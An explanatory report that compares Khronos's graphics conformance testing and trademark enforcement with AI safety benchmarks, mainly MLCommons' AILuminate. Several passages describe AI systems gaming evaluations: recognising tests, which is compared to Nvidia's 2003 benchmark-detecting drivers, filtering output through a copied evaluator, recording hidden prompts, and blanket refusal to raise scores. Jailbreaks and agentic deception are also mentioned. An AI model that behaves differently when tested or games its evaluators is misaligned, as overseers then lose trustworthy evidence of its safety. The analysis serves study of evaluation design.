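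The rules themselves needed revision. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes how a group at Imperial College London and SPIR-V experts at Google wrote a small mathematical model of them. They compared the model with the specification, the tests, the checking tool and the experts' judgement, and treated every disagreement as an error in at least one of these. Khronos's specification now includes their simpler rules. The group also used the model to generate shaders that had to follow a known path and record the path they took, which exposed bugs in compilers and translators from several vendors. This worked well because there is only one correct path through a program, even when more than one colour is acceptable for a pixel.

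Newer research has moved towards WebGPU, which gives web pages access to the graphics chip. Its conformance suite has thousands of fixed tests, and *Dynamic Conformance Testing of WebGPU Through Specification-Driven Mutation* (2026) attempts to extend them by generating altered versions. *DarthShader* (2024) covers random testing of the browser software that translates WebGPU shaders, where a malicious page could exploit a memory bug. These studies mainly concern browsers, so they add little to the count of faults in vendors' drivers, but they suggest that researchers still don't consider a fixed suite sufficient.

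None of this gives a reliable ranking of drivers. Donaldson points out that whether random testing finds bugs depends on how clever the method is and on how reliable the software already is, including any improvements from earlier testing. A new tool may therefore find nothing because the driver is excellent or because the tool is poor.

### Faults that depend on timing

A graphics chip runs thousands of threads, or copies of a program, at the same time, which creates faults that are particularly hard to test for. For example, one thread might write a result to memory and then set a flag to show that the result is ready, while a second thread checks the flag before reading the result. If the chip or the compiler reorders these steps, the second thread may see the new flag but read the old result.

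A program may see memory operations happen in an unexpected order, and sometimes the specification allows this. Its memory model defines which orders a program may observe and what the programmer must do to rule out unwanted ones. The driver or chip is at fault only if the programmer took those precautions and a forbidden order still appeared. That may happen only rarely, under particular timing, so one successful run is weak evidence that the driver and chip are correct.

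A strange result may also come from a mistake in the program being run. Donaldson and collaborators built a tool called GPUVerify to look for data races, in which two threads use the same memory without coordinating and at least one of them writes to it. They found several in publicly available benchmark programs. A tester therefore has to show that the program has no data races before attributing a strange result to the driver.

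Researchers have developed specialised tests for memory ordering. *WarpDRF* (2026), a paper on how threads in a graphics chip interact, cites GPUHarbor, which tests memory ordering on a large scale, and MC Mutants, which evaluates and improves the tests themselves. Work like MC Mutants matters for a conformance scheme because a faulty driver will usually pass a test that almost never triggers the forbidden result.

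### Drivers that recognise a test

The faults described so far were accidents, but a vendor can also write a driver that detects a particular test and behaves differently while that test runs. The best-documented case, from 2003, involves 3DMark03, a program that drew fixed 3D scenes and scored graphics cards on speed. Reviewers and computer makers relied heavily on these scores.

Members of Futuremark's testing programme had a version of its 3DMark03 benchmark with a camera that they could move freely. When they moved it off its normal path, parts of the scene looked wrong on Nvidia cards. Futuremark's *Audit Report* (2003) identified eight ways in which Nvidia's drivers detected parts of the benchmark. In one scene the driver cut off the sky just outside the normal camera's view, which saved work and was noticeable only if the camera was moved. In the same scene it replaced the water shader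 with a faster one that produced a similar but not identical picture.

Futuremark then made trivial changes to the benchmark, such as swapping two registers (temporary storage slots) in a shader, that left the card's workload the same. All eight mechanisms stopped working. On one test system, the score of a GeForce FX 5900 Ultra fell about 19%, from 5,806 to 4,679. (Futuremark reported 24.1%, which is the difference as a share of the lower score.) The score of a card from Nvidia's rival ATI fell 1.9%, almost all of it in one scene, and Futuremark concluded that ATI's driver had detected that scene too.

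The fix did not last. In *NVIDIA Detonator FX 45.23*, a review of a later Nvidia driver, Weinand found that the mechanisms were working again, and the FX 5900 Ultra's score rose from 4,729 to 5,715. Weinand called them "optimizations", while Futuremark called them cheats. Futuremark was not neutral, since its business depended on people trusting the benchmark and Nvidia had left its testing programme. But anyone with the card and both versions of the benchmark could check the difference in scores.

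3DMark03 was a speed benchmark, not a conformance suite, so this case doesn't show that anyone has cheated on Khronos's tests. The incentives also differ, because a higher benchmark score sells more cards, while conformance results aren't ranked. Still, a company struggling to fix a bug before a launch might be tempted to write a special case for the test that reveals it. Khronos doesn't explain in the process document why it has a rule against promoting "back doors". The rule may be a response to a real incident or simply a precaution.

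A driver can easily be written to detect a fixed, public suite. OpenGL's confidential tests offer little protection, because the adopters who can see them are the companies that would have a reason to cheat. A better check would be to rewrite some tests without changing their meaning and run them on a finished driver. Futuremark did this when it swapped the registers, and GLFuzz works in a very similar way. The same check would be useful for AI models, which may recognise a test for different reasons. But the altered tests would have to be new each time, as Nvidia's later driver showed.

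### Vulkan SC and the separate question of safety

Some graphics drivers run displays in aircraft and cars, where a wrong picture could kill someone. In March 2022, Khronos released Vulkan SC ("safety-critical"), a version of Vulkan for these uses. According to slides from IEEE (2022), the previous standard of this kind was OpenGL SC 2.0.

Vulkan SC makes a driver's behaviour easier to predict. For example, an application can limit its memory in advance, so the system doesn't have to allocate more while the aircraft is flying. Vulkan SC has its own conformance suite, and companies including CoreAVI and Nvidia have conformant products.

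A pass doesn't certify any of these products as safe. Khronos Group's *Khronos Releases Vulkan SC 1.0 Open Standard for Safety-Critical Accelerated Graphics* (2022) refers to separate safety standards: DO-178C for aircraft, ISO 26262 for cars, IEC 61508 for industrial equipment and IEC 62304 for medical devices. According to EE World's *Khronos Group open standard covers functional safety for graphics compute acceleration tasks*, the conformance tests can help the company that builds the complete system "generate certification evidence packages". NVIDIA describes Vulkan SC as a way to reduce the cost and effort of certifying a whole system under ISO 26262, but that certification remains a separate step.

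The results are therefore one part of a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The rest of the argument must cover matters outside the graphics specification, such as what the driver of a car sees if the display freezes and whether anything warns them.

NVIDIA gives the example of a "confidence view", a dashboard display of what a car's AI has detected on the road around it. If the AI fails to detect a pedestrian, a perfect graphics driver would draw an empty road, following the software's commands exactly. The graphics driver would conform fully to Vulkan SC, but the display would be dangerously wrong.

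Khronos Group says its conformance process is meant to "promote consistent multi-vendor implementations" and to define conformance objectively. The mark is a claim about compatibility, which the tests support reasonably well. For safety, Khronos relies on other organisations' industry-specific standards and their methods for judging a whole system.

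## What can a trademark owner enforce, and what lies beyond its reach?

Suppose a customer runs the tests on version 1.2 of Larch's driver and reports the failure while Larch is still selling the cards in boxes with the OpenGL logo. Larch's licence covers only conformant products, so the owner of the mark can demand that Larch stop using the logo. If Larch refuses, it can lose the licence and face an injunction, a court order to stop. But if Larch removes the logo, trademark law gives the owner no power to make it fix the driver or withdraw the cards.

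A company that never signed a license can also infringe the trademark by printing the logo. To win in a US court, the owner must show that it has a protectable mark, that the other company used the mark without permission on goods or services in interstate commerce, and that this use is likely to confuse consumers.

The adopters agreement makes an injunction easier to get. Khronos Group requires each adopter to accept in advance that misuse of a mark could cause irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot repair. Courts look for such harm before they order someone to stop. An adopter must also change or drop its use of a mark immediately if the mark's owner asks. Khronos licenses the OpenGL name from another company, so enforcing this requirement may depend on that company rather than on Khronos, which runs the scheme.

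### Ordinary trademarks and certification marks

An ordinary trademark tells buyers which company a product comes from, while a certification mark tells them the product meets the mark owner's standard. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Certification mark applications* gives the example of a dishwasher that carries both. The LG logo identifies the brand, and the Energy Star logo means the US Environmental Protection Agency has certified the machine as energy-efficient. An owner cannot register one mark as both types for the same goods, because the two meanings would confuse consumers.

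Khronos describes its arrangement as a trademark licence, although the OpenGL name on a graphics card works much like a certification mark. An AI safety scheme could take either route, but the owner's duties would differ:

| | Ordinary trademark, US | Certification mark, US | Certification mark, EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's own products | May carry the mark | Owner may not make or market goods that carry the mark | Owner may not supply goods or services of the kind it certifies |
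| Choice of users | Owner generally chooses its licensees | Owner may not discriminate against anyone who meets the standard | Rules may not discriminate without due justification |
| Published criteria | None required | Owner files its standards with the trademark office | Owner files rules on what it certifies, how it tests and what sanctions apply |
| Poor quality control | Owner may be held to have abandoned the mark | Anyone harmed may petition to cancel the registration | Rules must cover testing and sanctions |

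The US duties come mainly from a list of grounds for cancellation in the U.S. Code's *Cancellation of registration*. Anyone who believes a registration damages them can petition to cancel it at any time, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can apply too. They can argue that the owner does not control the mark, sells the certified goods itself, lets people use the mark for purposes other than certification, or "discriminately refuses to certify" someone who maintains the standard.

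The duty not to discriminate would matter in AI because a few large developers that owned an ordinary trademark could turn away a small rival whose model had passed every test, unless competition law stopped them. With a certification mark, the rival could try to have the registration cancelled, so the owner would want criteria it could defend as objective. EUIPO, the EU's trademark office, gives a lack of objective criteria as an example of unjustified discrimination. The Linux Foundation, which helps open-source software projects set up conformance marks, similarly warns that subjective judgements can look like favouritism. A standard that required only "responsible" development would be hard to apply without inviting that complaint.

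The EU introduced its version of these rules in *Regulation (EU) 2017/1001 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017). IPPT's *Article 83* shows that the regulation is stricter than US law about the owner's own business. US law, read literally, would let an AI developer own a certification mark as long as the mark never appeared on its own models, but EU law would not let the developer own one while it was in the business of supplying models. A consortium might avoid this problem, even if every member sells models, because it is legally separate from its members.

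Certification marks also require some useful disclosure. According to IPPT's *Article 17*, the rules for an EU mark must specify which characteristics are certified, who may use the mark and how the certifying body will test. That would help an outsider answer two of the four questions, who checked and what counts as a breach, but the law doesn't require the tests to be good.

An owner that stops checking can lose its rights. In the US, poor control is a ground for cancelling a certification mark, and courts can also treat an ordinary trademark as abandoned if the owner licenses it without controlling quality. Heavner and Segers (2025), writing for the law firm Finnegan, therefore advise certifiers to keep full and exclusive control over the use of their marks. But a weak scheme can survive for a long time if nobody with a reason to challenge it knows the checks have lapsed.

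### Sun v. Microsoft

In the late 1990s Sun Microsystems sued Microsoft to enforce a mark that worked much like Khronos's. Sun had developed the Java programming language so that one program could run on any operating system. In March 1996 Microsoft agreed to pay $3.75 million a year for the right to use and modify Java, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Sun Microsystems, Inc. v. Microsoft Corporation* (1999). Microsoft's versions had to pass Sun's compatibility tests, and a linked trademark licence let Microsoft put the "Java Compatible" logo only on products that passed.

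Microsoft released Internet Explorer 4.0 on 30 September 1997, with the logo on its website and CD packaging. Sun tested the browser within a week, reported the failures to Microsoft on 7 October and sued the same day.

*Sun Microsystems, Inc. v. Microsoft Corp.* (N.D. Cal. 1998) reports that Microsoft's browser produced about 900 errors on one of the most important tests, which looked for additions, deletions or changes in Java's standard set of public commands. Of these, 792 came from a component that the licence allowed Microsoft to leave out if it made the component available elsewhere. Microsoft said the other 100 or so came from deliberate changes. The browser also failed all 239 tests of the Java Native Interface (JNI), which connects Java programs to code written for a particular system.

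Microsoft did not seriously dispute these results. It argued instead that they didn't breach the contract:

- Sun was using the wrong test suite, since its newer version of Java broke a promise to stay compatible with older ones.
- The licence let Microsoft alter the contents of Sun's standard components as long as it kept their names.
- A product did not have to pass every test, because Sun had accepted an earlier browser that failed several.
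- The contract allowed Sun to claim money but not an injunction.
- Consumers didn't know exactly what the logo meant, so it could not confuse them.

Judge Ronald Whyte thought Sun was likely to win on all of these points. Microsoft's argument about the earlier browser had some basis, because that browser had failed fifteen tests and Sun had made Microsoft fix only two. But Whyte concluded that Microsoft had to pass every test unless Sun agreed otherwise, and Microsoft had not given Sun a chance to review the new results. Khronos's written waivers record which departures from the tests it has accepted, which leaves less room for this kind of dispute.

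The argument about remedies also had some basis. During the negotiations, Microsoft had rejected Sun's proposed clause on irreparable harm and injunctions. Sun still got its injunction, but only after persuading Whyte that the limit on remedies did not apply. Khronos's agreement contains a clause like the one Sun proposed.

Whyte's answer to the point about confusion was that the logo implied Sun's approval, which the browser did not have, whatever consumers knew about the tests. Infringement therefore depends on the owner's approval, not on whether the product works well. The owner of an AI safety mark could use the same argument against an unapproved model that carried the mark, even if the model was safe. If a properly approved model later proved dangerous, the owner would have no infringement claim until it withdrew approval or the developer broke the licence.

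On 24 March 1998, about four months after Sun asked for an injunction, Whyte ordered Microsoft to stop using the logo on the browser and a related programming kit until they passed. Microsoft had 30 days to remove the logo from its website and withdraw the packaged products or cover the logo on them, for example with stickers. Sun had to put up $1 million in case the injunction proved wrong. The order was preliminary, based on Sun's likely success at trial, but Microsoft did not appeal it.

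The order did not stop Microsoft from distributing its version of Java without the logo. Sun tried to stop that with a copyright claim, and in November 1998 Whyte barred Microsoft from shipping operating systems or browsers with Java unless they supported JNI. The Ninth Circuit set this second order aside in August 1999. It agreed that Microsoft had probably broken the contract, but it was unclear whether the compatibility rules limited the permission to use Java or were separate promises. Breaking a limit on the permission could infringe copyright, while breaking a separate promise would give Sun an ordinary contract claim, without the presumption of irreparable harm that then made copyright injunctions easier to get.

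Sun later lost that argument. In *Sun Microsystems, Inc. v. Microsoft Corp* (2000), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to restore the injunction on copyright grounds. A conformance licence should probably make passing the tests a condition of the permission itself. Khronos does this for the marks, which it licenses "solely with conformant Product(s)".

The companies settled in January 2001. Microsoft (2001) agreed to pay Sun $20 million, equal to a little over five years of licence fees, and could keep shipping its existing Java products for seven years. It also agreed not to use the logo, which it said it had not used since 1998. According to Sun's announcement, published by Scoop as *Sun, Microsoft Settle Lawsuit*, the court would make the ban on unauthorised use permanent, and any future versions had to pass Sun's tests.

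Both sides claimed success. Sun's chief executive, Scott McNealy, called the settlement a victory for licensees and consumers. Microsoft stressed that it was free to develop competing technology and promoted its new .NET platform in the same announcement. *Java Suit Settled* (2001), by the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft, judged that the outcome vindicated Microsoft's legal and strategic tactics. Sun protected the meaning of its logo fairly quickly, but it could not make Microsoft remain a committed supplier of compatible Java, which was what Sun had wanted from the licence.

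### Mesa and the use of a name

A trademark owner also cannot stop people from mentioning the mark truthfully. A reviewer can write that a driver fails the OpenGL tests, and a rival can say that its product is not OpenGL conformant. Neither needs a licence, because neither suggests that the owner has approved anything.

Mesa, the collection of open-source drivers, relied on careful wording of this kind for years. Mesa's older *Disclaimer* describes a graphics library with commands "very similar" to OpenGL's. Brian Paul, who wrote the library, had no OpenGL licence from Silicon Graphics and did not claim that Mesa was a compatible replacement. The notice also includes a request not to call the library "MesaGL", "for legal reasons". Mesa still spread, and Paul released the core code under a permissive licence that let anyone copy, change and sell it and allowed its integration into XFree86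 and X.Org, two versions of the window system used on Linux.

The notice also states that Silicon Graphics had authorised Mesa's use of OpenGL's command syntax, so Mesa does not prove that anyone could have copied the interface over the company's objections. But that permission did not extend to using the name as a brand. Programmers could get most of the practical benefit of OpenGL from a library whose developers disclaimed any right to call it OpenGL.

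Mesa's current notice, *License and Copyright*, states that Mesa implements OpenGL, although not every driver is formally conformant. It still warns against using the name "MesaGL".

An AI developer could similarly follow a published safety standard and describe its own results without ever applying for the mark. If the description were accurate, the public might lose little. A claim such as "built to the highest safety standards" on a developer's website would be more of a problem, because no scheme is likely to get exclusive rights over such ordinary words. A mark has to distinguish certified products from others, and a US registration can be cancelled if the mark becomes the generic name for the goods. Trademark law would therefore let the owner control a distinctive name and logo, but not most of what developers say about safety.

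Public awareness of the mark can partly close this gap, because buyers who expect to see it may be suspicious of a vague claim without it. Where buyers don't know the mark, a vague claim costs less and may sell a product just as well.

### False claims made without the mark

Other laws cover some of these claims. The federal statute that Sun used for its trademark claim also prohibits advertising that misrepresents the "nature, characteristics, qualities, or geographic origin" of goods or services. A company can sue a competitor under that statute even if the competitor never used the company's mark. Consumers generally cannot, so they depend on regulators and other laws. Sun's *Amended Complaint* included claims of false advertising and unfair competition alongside trademark infringement, and these additional claims turned out to be useful.

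By 1999 Microsoft had stopped using the logo, but its programmer documentation still described some of its additions to Java as following Sun's specification and as "an approved method" of extending the language. Microsoft had also advertised its version of Java as the "official" one for Windows. In January 2000 the federal district court for Northern California barred these claims under the state's unfair-competition law (*Sun Microsystems, Inc. v. Microsoft Corp*, 2000). The court also required Microsoft's products to support the Java Native Interface (JNI), and its programming tools to warn users that programs written with its additions might not run elsewhere. It refused to stop Microsoft from offering the additions or licensing them to others, as long as Microsoft didn't mislead programmers about them.

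This is close to the situation of a developer that announces "we comply with the safety standard" without using the logo, which can be unlawful on its own. But Whyte could check Microsoft's claim against the relevant section of Java's specification. That section allowed extra information in a program file only if it did not change what the program meant, and Microsoft's additions did change it. A safety standard that left its key terms undefined would give a judge much less to work with, and a developer could reasonably say that it had followed its own reading of the standard.

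Lawsuits also bring out evidence that no test would reveal. Whyte quoted internal Microsoft documents, including a plan to "eliminate/contain cross-platform Java by growing the polluted Java market". A rival suing an AI developer might similarly obtain records of failed evaluations or of discussions about how to word a claim, which would be valuable because outsiders usually can't rerun a developer's private tests. But litigation is slow and expensive, and a rival has little reason to sue if it makes equally vague claims itself.

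California law also required Sun to show that the practice was likely to recur, because a court could not ban it just for having happened in the past. Microsoft said it had dropped the "official" label and removed the disputed passages, but Whyte issued the order, partly because the newer claims resembled the older ones. A developer that deletes a false safety claim as soon as someone complains might avoid such an injunction, even though readers have already seen the claim.

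### TRUSTe and the checks that never happened

Regulators can act for consumers, and sometimes the certifier makes the false claim. The company TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites and apps. Its customers included NFL.com and the messaging service WeChat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). TRUSTe told the public that it rechecked every seal holder each year.

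The FTC alleged in November 2014 that TRUSTe had skipped these annual checks more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It also accused the company of misrepresenting itself as a non-profit. TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, said the company regretted failing to meet its own standards but called the problems isolated. TRUSTe put the missed checks at under 10% of the total, according to Winston & Strawn's *Seal program TRUSTe settles FTC charges*.

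If both figures are right, TRUSTe was responsible for more than 10,000 annual checks and did most of them. But the seal looked the same whether or not the check had been done, so someone looking at a particular site's seal could not tell whether TRUSTe had skipped that site's check.

The settlement cost TRUSTe $200,000, less than $200 for each missed check. The final order bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process, its corporate status or who takes part in its programmes, and from giving other companies inaccurate wording to use (FTC, 2015). TRUSTe must also give the FTC more detailed reports on its work under US children's privacy rules and keep comprehensive records of that work for ten years.

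The payment seems too small to deter a certifier that would save more than $200 by skipping a check. The publicity and the reporting duties may have hurt more. The delay is also worrying. The FTC announced its case about eight years after the earliest missed checks, and an AI model can be launched and retired in much less time.

The legal theory would carry over to AI fairly easily. A certifier that promised to retest models every year and then didn't would be deceiving the public, even if every model was safe. But the theory only works if the certifier makes a definite promise. TRUSTe got into trouble because it had advertised annual checks, and a certifier that promised only to review models "as appropriate" would be much harder to accuse of deception.

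### Who pays when a certified product does harm

Suppose a hospital buys a display whose graphics driver is conformant. The driver draws a scan wrongly, a patient is injured, and a court orders the display's maker, which is also the adopter, to pay $5 million. The maker might try to recover some of that money from Khronos, arguing that the tests should have caught the fault.

It would probably get nothing, because the Khronos Group provides everything under the adopters agreement "as is", disclaims any warranty of quality, error-free operation or fitness for a particular purpose, and neither side can claim indirect losses from the other. The agreement also caps each side's total liability at $100,000, so even a successful claim would cover at most 2% of the judgment.

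The agreement also shifts some risk to the adopter. If an adopter uses the mark in breach of the terms and someone sues the mark's owner over it, the adopter has to cover the owner's losses and reasonable legal fees. The $100,000 cap may limit this protection. A similar promise about misuse of the test software is expressly subject to the cap. The promise about the mark doesn't mention it, but the cap is worded broadly enough that an adopter could argue it applies there too.

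These terms don't bind the patient, who never signed them. The patient could sue the certifier for negligence, but would usually have to show that the certifier owed a duty of care and that its carelessness contributed to the injury. The outcome would depend on the country and on the wording of the mark. A hospital could hardly claim to have relied on "Conformant with OpenGL 4.6" as a medical safety check, because the phrase is about graphics commands, but it could make that claim about a mark containing the word "safe".

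The owner of an AI safety mark would therefore have a financial reason to promise as little as possible. It could limit the mark to named tests on a named version and add a disclaimer that passing does not mean the model is safe. That would be more honest than an unqualified safety seal, but many people would see only the logo. Terms like Khronos's would also leave developers with nearly all the cost of a bad certification, while the certifier would risk little except its reputation. Unlimited liability would give it a much stronger reason to be careful, though a small non-profit might then decide it couldn't afford to certify anyone.

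## Which AI safety marks and certificates already exist, and what do they attest?

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium, grades the safety of chatbots under a trademarked name, AILuminate. It is the AI scheme most like OpenGL's, because companies in the industry helped write the tests, every grade is tied to a numbered version of the tests, and trademark terms limit what a developer may say about its result. The main difference is that MLCommons runs its official tests itself and keeps them secret, while Khronos publishes most of its tests and leaves the maker to run them.

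Most other AI certificates do not attest to a model's behaviour. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI work.

### What AILuminate tests

MLCommons grew out of a group that had measured the speed of AI hardware since 2018, according to *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced version 1.0 of its benchmark. Its board includes academics and both small and large companies. People from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part in the working group behind the benchmark, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. As at Khronos, companies whose products are tested have therefore helped to shape the tests.

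A server sends the chatbot each test prompt with no follow-up and records the reply. An automatic evaluator labels each reply "violating" or "non-violating", and the grade depends on the share of violating replies.

The prompts cover twelve hazards. Five could cause physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas. Another five are defamation, hate, breaches of privacy, non-violent crimes and violations of intellectual property. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, matter only in some settings. The practice set and the official set each have 1,000 prompts per hazard, for a total of 24,000 per language. Some prompts imitate users who ask outright for something harmful, and others imitate users who add a misleading excuse, such as being a safety researcher, but none imitate expert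 attackers.

AILuminate's specification, called the assessment standard, allows a chatbot to write a scene in which one bank robber urges another on, but not to urge the user to rob a bank. The chatbot may give medical or legal advice as long as it adds a disclaimer, and the evaluator ignores whether the advice is correct. A chatbot that gets a drug dose badly wrong therefore complies with the rule on specialised advice if it tells the user to consult a doctor.

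All twelve hazards concern what a chatbot writes in a single reply. A good grade does not indicate whether a model would deceive its developer or misuse tools when working as an agent, or whether it is useful. MLCommons acknowledges in *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* that a system could avoid hazardous replies by producing nothing useful, but expects this to be rare.

### Hidden prompts and a secret evaluator

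MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes three ways for developers to practise for the official test. A demo test uses 1,200 freely licensed prompts and an open-source evaluator. An offline practice test uses the full practice set and also has an open-source evaluator. An online practice test adds MLCommons' private evaluator. Only the official test, which uses 12,000 hidden prompts and the private evaluator, produces a result that anyone may publish.

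The private evaluator, which is the scheme's test oracle, consists of several language models, some of them trained further for this job on replies that were each labelled by three human raters. MLCommons doesn't disclose which models it uses or how it combines their outputs. Ghosh and colleagues give a good reason for this. A developer with a copy of the evaluator could build it into a chatbot as a filter and get a perfect score for a system that still wasn't perfectly safe.

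Because of this secrecy, a developer that gets a poor AILuminate grade sees only the final report, not the prompts its chatbot failed. It can email MLCommons with questions, whereas Khronos's adopters can challenge a faulty test. Outsiders have to trust MLCommons in a way that buyers of graphics cards don't have to trust Khronos, because no competitor reviews the result and outsiders can't rerun the official test.

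Hiding the prompts is probably worth this drawback, because developers can game a fixed test that everyone can study, as Nvidia did with its drivers in 2003. But the prompts aren't completely hidden, because when MLCommons tests a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers, it sends the official prompts to those servers. Ghosh and colleagues list this among the ways the benchmark could fail. In its FAQ, MLCommons asks developers not to record the prompts and argues that there is "little to no long-term incentive" to cheat, but that argument is hard to reconcile with the effort MLCommons puts into preventing cheating.

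MLCommons has been unusually open about such weaknesses. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) scores benchmarks on how easily they could mislead their users, and its first list of problems came from the team that built AILuminate's predecessor.

### From violating replies to a grade

A system's score S is the percentage of its replies that the evaluator labels as violating. MLCommons divides this by the score of a reference system:

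S* = S / S_ref

To set the reference, MLCommons looks at "accessible" models, which for version 1.0 meant models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and fairly open weights. It takes the two that do best on the benchmark and uses the worse score of the two. Suppose those two models violate the standard in 3% and 4% of replies. The reference score is then 4%, and the grades for a test of 12,000 prompts work out as follows:

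| Grade | Rule | Violating replies in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | S is at most 0.1% | 12 or fewer |
| Very Good | S* is at most 0.5 | 13 to 240 |
| Good | S* is between 0.5 and 1.5 | 241 to 719 |
| Fair | S* is at least 1.5 but below 3 | 720 to 1,439 |
| Poor | S* is 3 or more | 1,440 or more |

Only "Excellent" is an absolute standard. The other grades compare a chatbot with small models of the same period, so if the whole field were unsafe, an unsafe chatbot could still be graded "Good". On the scale in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a draft test of resistance to attack, "Good" is a grade most buyers would find reassuring, but it covered systems that broke the rules in 7.7% to 23.1% of their replies, by the evaluator's count.

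Ghosh and colleagues also expect the reference to improve over time, raising the level needed for each grade. An AILuminate grade can therefore change because other companies' models have changed, whereas a driver either passes or fails Khronos's tests.

### How often the evaluator is wrong

The newest error figures come from *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. The evaluator passed 16.4% of the replies that humans had labelled violating and flagged 37.9% of those that humans had labelled safe. In an earlier draft, the evaluator missed 17.1% of violations and flagged 29.7% of safe replies, and MLCommons described these rates as "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions".

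These percentages can't hold across the whole benchmark. An evaluator that flagged 37.9% of all safe replies would report at least that share of violations for any chatbot, but Maple and colleagues report an average rate of 18.65% under attack. Most likely, the labelled sample contained harder cases than the full benchmark, where many replies are plain refusals. The sample was also fairly small, at 859 replies to attacks built from 15 prompts. Nine people labelled the first 40 replies and agreed well on the final verdict, but only one person labelled each of the rest. So the evaluator clearly makes many mistakes on difficult replies, but its error rate on ordinary ones is uncertain.

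Grading against a reference system removes some of the effect of evaluator error. An evaluator that is too harsh on every system is also too harsh on the reference, so the ratio changes less than the raw score. This doesn't work when the evaluator is harsher on one chatbot's style of answering than on another's. Ghosh and colleagues warn that the range of error around a result can span more than one grade, so the difference between Good and Very Good may not mean much for a system near the boundary.

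### The published grades

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists 15 systems for version 1.0 in English. None was rated Excellent. Four were Very Good, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's small Gemma 2 9b. Eight were Good, among them OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Two were Fair. The only one rated Poor was OLMo, an older research model that MLCommons had included as a control.

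The two systems graded Fair came from the French company Mistral, and both rose to Good when MLCommons tested them with a filter on their output. The same model can therefore have two grades, and the lower one applies to a buyer who takes the model without the filter. Under MLCommons' strict definition of a system under test, any change that affects how a prompt becomes a reply creates a different system, even a change to the standing instructions or the setting that controls randomness. Khronos is less strict about new driver versions.

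Some names in the list don't meet the definition. Unlike "Claude 3.5 Sonnet 20241022", "GPT-4o (API)" doesn't identify a dated release, so someone using GPT-4o six months later could not tell from the name alone whether it was the system that MLCommons had graded.

Developers can also keep their systems off the list. The French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* names three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, that qualified for testing but are missing from the results because their providers prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit them. The same page says the tests have only "negative predictive power", meaning they can reveal a weakness but can't establish that a model is safe.

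### What a developer may say about its grade

According to MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines*, the name identifies the source of the benchmark and its results, as an ordinary trademark does. It doesn't certify the chatbot. MLCommons does not license a badge, and the guidelines grant no licence to use the name or logo, allowing only factual references to official results.

A developer that wants to advertise its grade must name the system, the language, and the full name and version of the benchmark. It must also give the date it looked up the result and include a trademark notice in a footnote. For example, the maker of a hypothetical chatbot, Heron Chat 2.1, could not simply call it "rated Good by AILuminate". It would have to write that Heron Chat 2.1 got a top-level grade of Good in version 1.0 of the official benchmark for general-purpose chatbots, in US English. This wording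 is clumsy for an advertisement, but readers can see which product and benchmark version the claim covers. The developer may compare the grade only with others from the same version and language, and may not suggest that MLCommons endorses it.

The guidelines also prohibit anyone from publishing unofficial results, including results from the demo and practice tests. This prevents a developer from presenting its best practice run as a grade. It would also keep a critic from publishing serious failures found by running the practice prompts on a popular chatbot. MLCommons probably couldn't enforce the ban against such a critic through trademark law, which doesn't stop people from mentioning a mark truthfully. It might have a better claim under the terms on which it distributes the practice prompts.

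Ghosh and colleagues describe three possible penalties for developers that break the rules: restricted access to the trademarks, a public correction, and a permanent ban from the benchmark, which can follow even an accidental violation. Public correction is a useful power that Khronos mostly lacks under its adopters agreement. The rules require the advertised system to have the same weights, standing instructions and safety features as the one tested, but MLCommons relies partly on developers' periodic declarations to learn that a system has changed. The rules also discourage tricks that raise the score without making the system safer, such as training a chatbot to refuse anything that touches on the twelve hazards.

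Unlike OpenGL passes, MLCommons grades expire. Once MLCommons retires a version of its test, developers that publish results from it must label them "obsolete". This suits AI, where a two-year-old test may be far too easy, but it makes a grade less useful to the developer that earned it.

MLCommons provides the benchmark and trademarks "as is", without warranty of any kind, and disclaims liability even for its own gross negligence. Khronos, by comparison, accepts liability of up to $100,000. Under the MLCommons terms, a hospital that chose a chatbot because of its grade and came to harm would be unlikely to recover anything from MLCommons.

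### AILuminate in late 2026

MLCommons has expanded its set of tests. Its safety benchmark had reached version 1.4 by October 2026, and it counts 109 models benchmarked across all its tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, reports that several leading models earned grades of Good or Very Good in normal use, and that every model did worse under attack.

The October release by Maple and colleagues is the first full version of the jailbreak test, which MLCommons had promised for the first quarter of the year in *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*. The test covers eight models with downloadable weights, from companies such as DeepSeek, Google, Moonshot and OpenAI. Their average rate of violating replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, although three of the eight had lower rates under attack. The researchers could not tell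 whether those three had detected the attacks, failed to understand them, or confused the evaluator.

The release has obvious gaps as evidence for buyers. It leaves out the closed models that most people use, partly because their providers' terms may forbid this kind of testing. It starts from 264 prompts drawn from the practice set, which developers can already obtain. Only three small models completed the test, so the reference system, defined as the second best of the small models, was apparently the middle of three. Maple and colleagues present the release largely as a study of how to build a reliable test, which seems the right way to read it.

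MLCommons also wants to offer something closer to a mark. In February 2026 it announced a Global Assurance Program, backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. The plan includes a testing service for developers and a "risk label" that would turn benchmark results into a simple sign for buyers of AI systems. The announcement (MLCommons, 2026) describes the label as an aim and gives no terms for using it. If the label appears on products, MLCommons will need a licence, a rule for updated products and a way to settle disputes, all of which Khronos has and AILuminate lacks.

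### ISO/IEC 42001 and the management of AI

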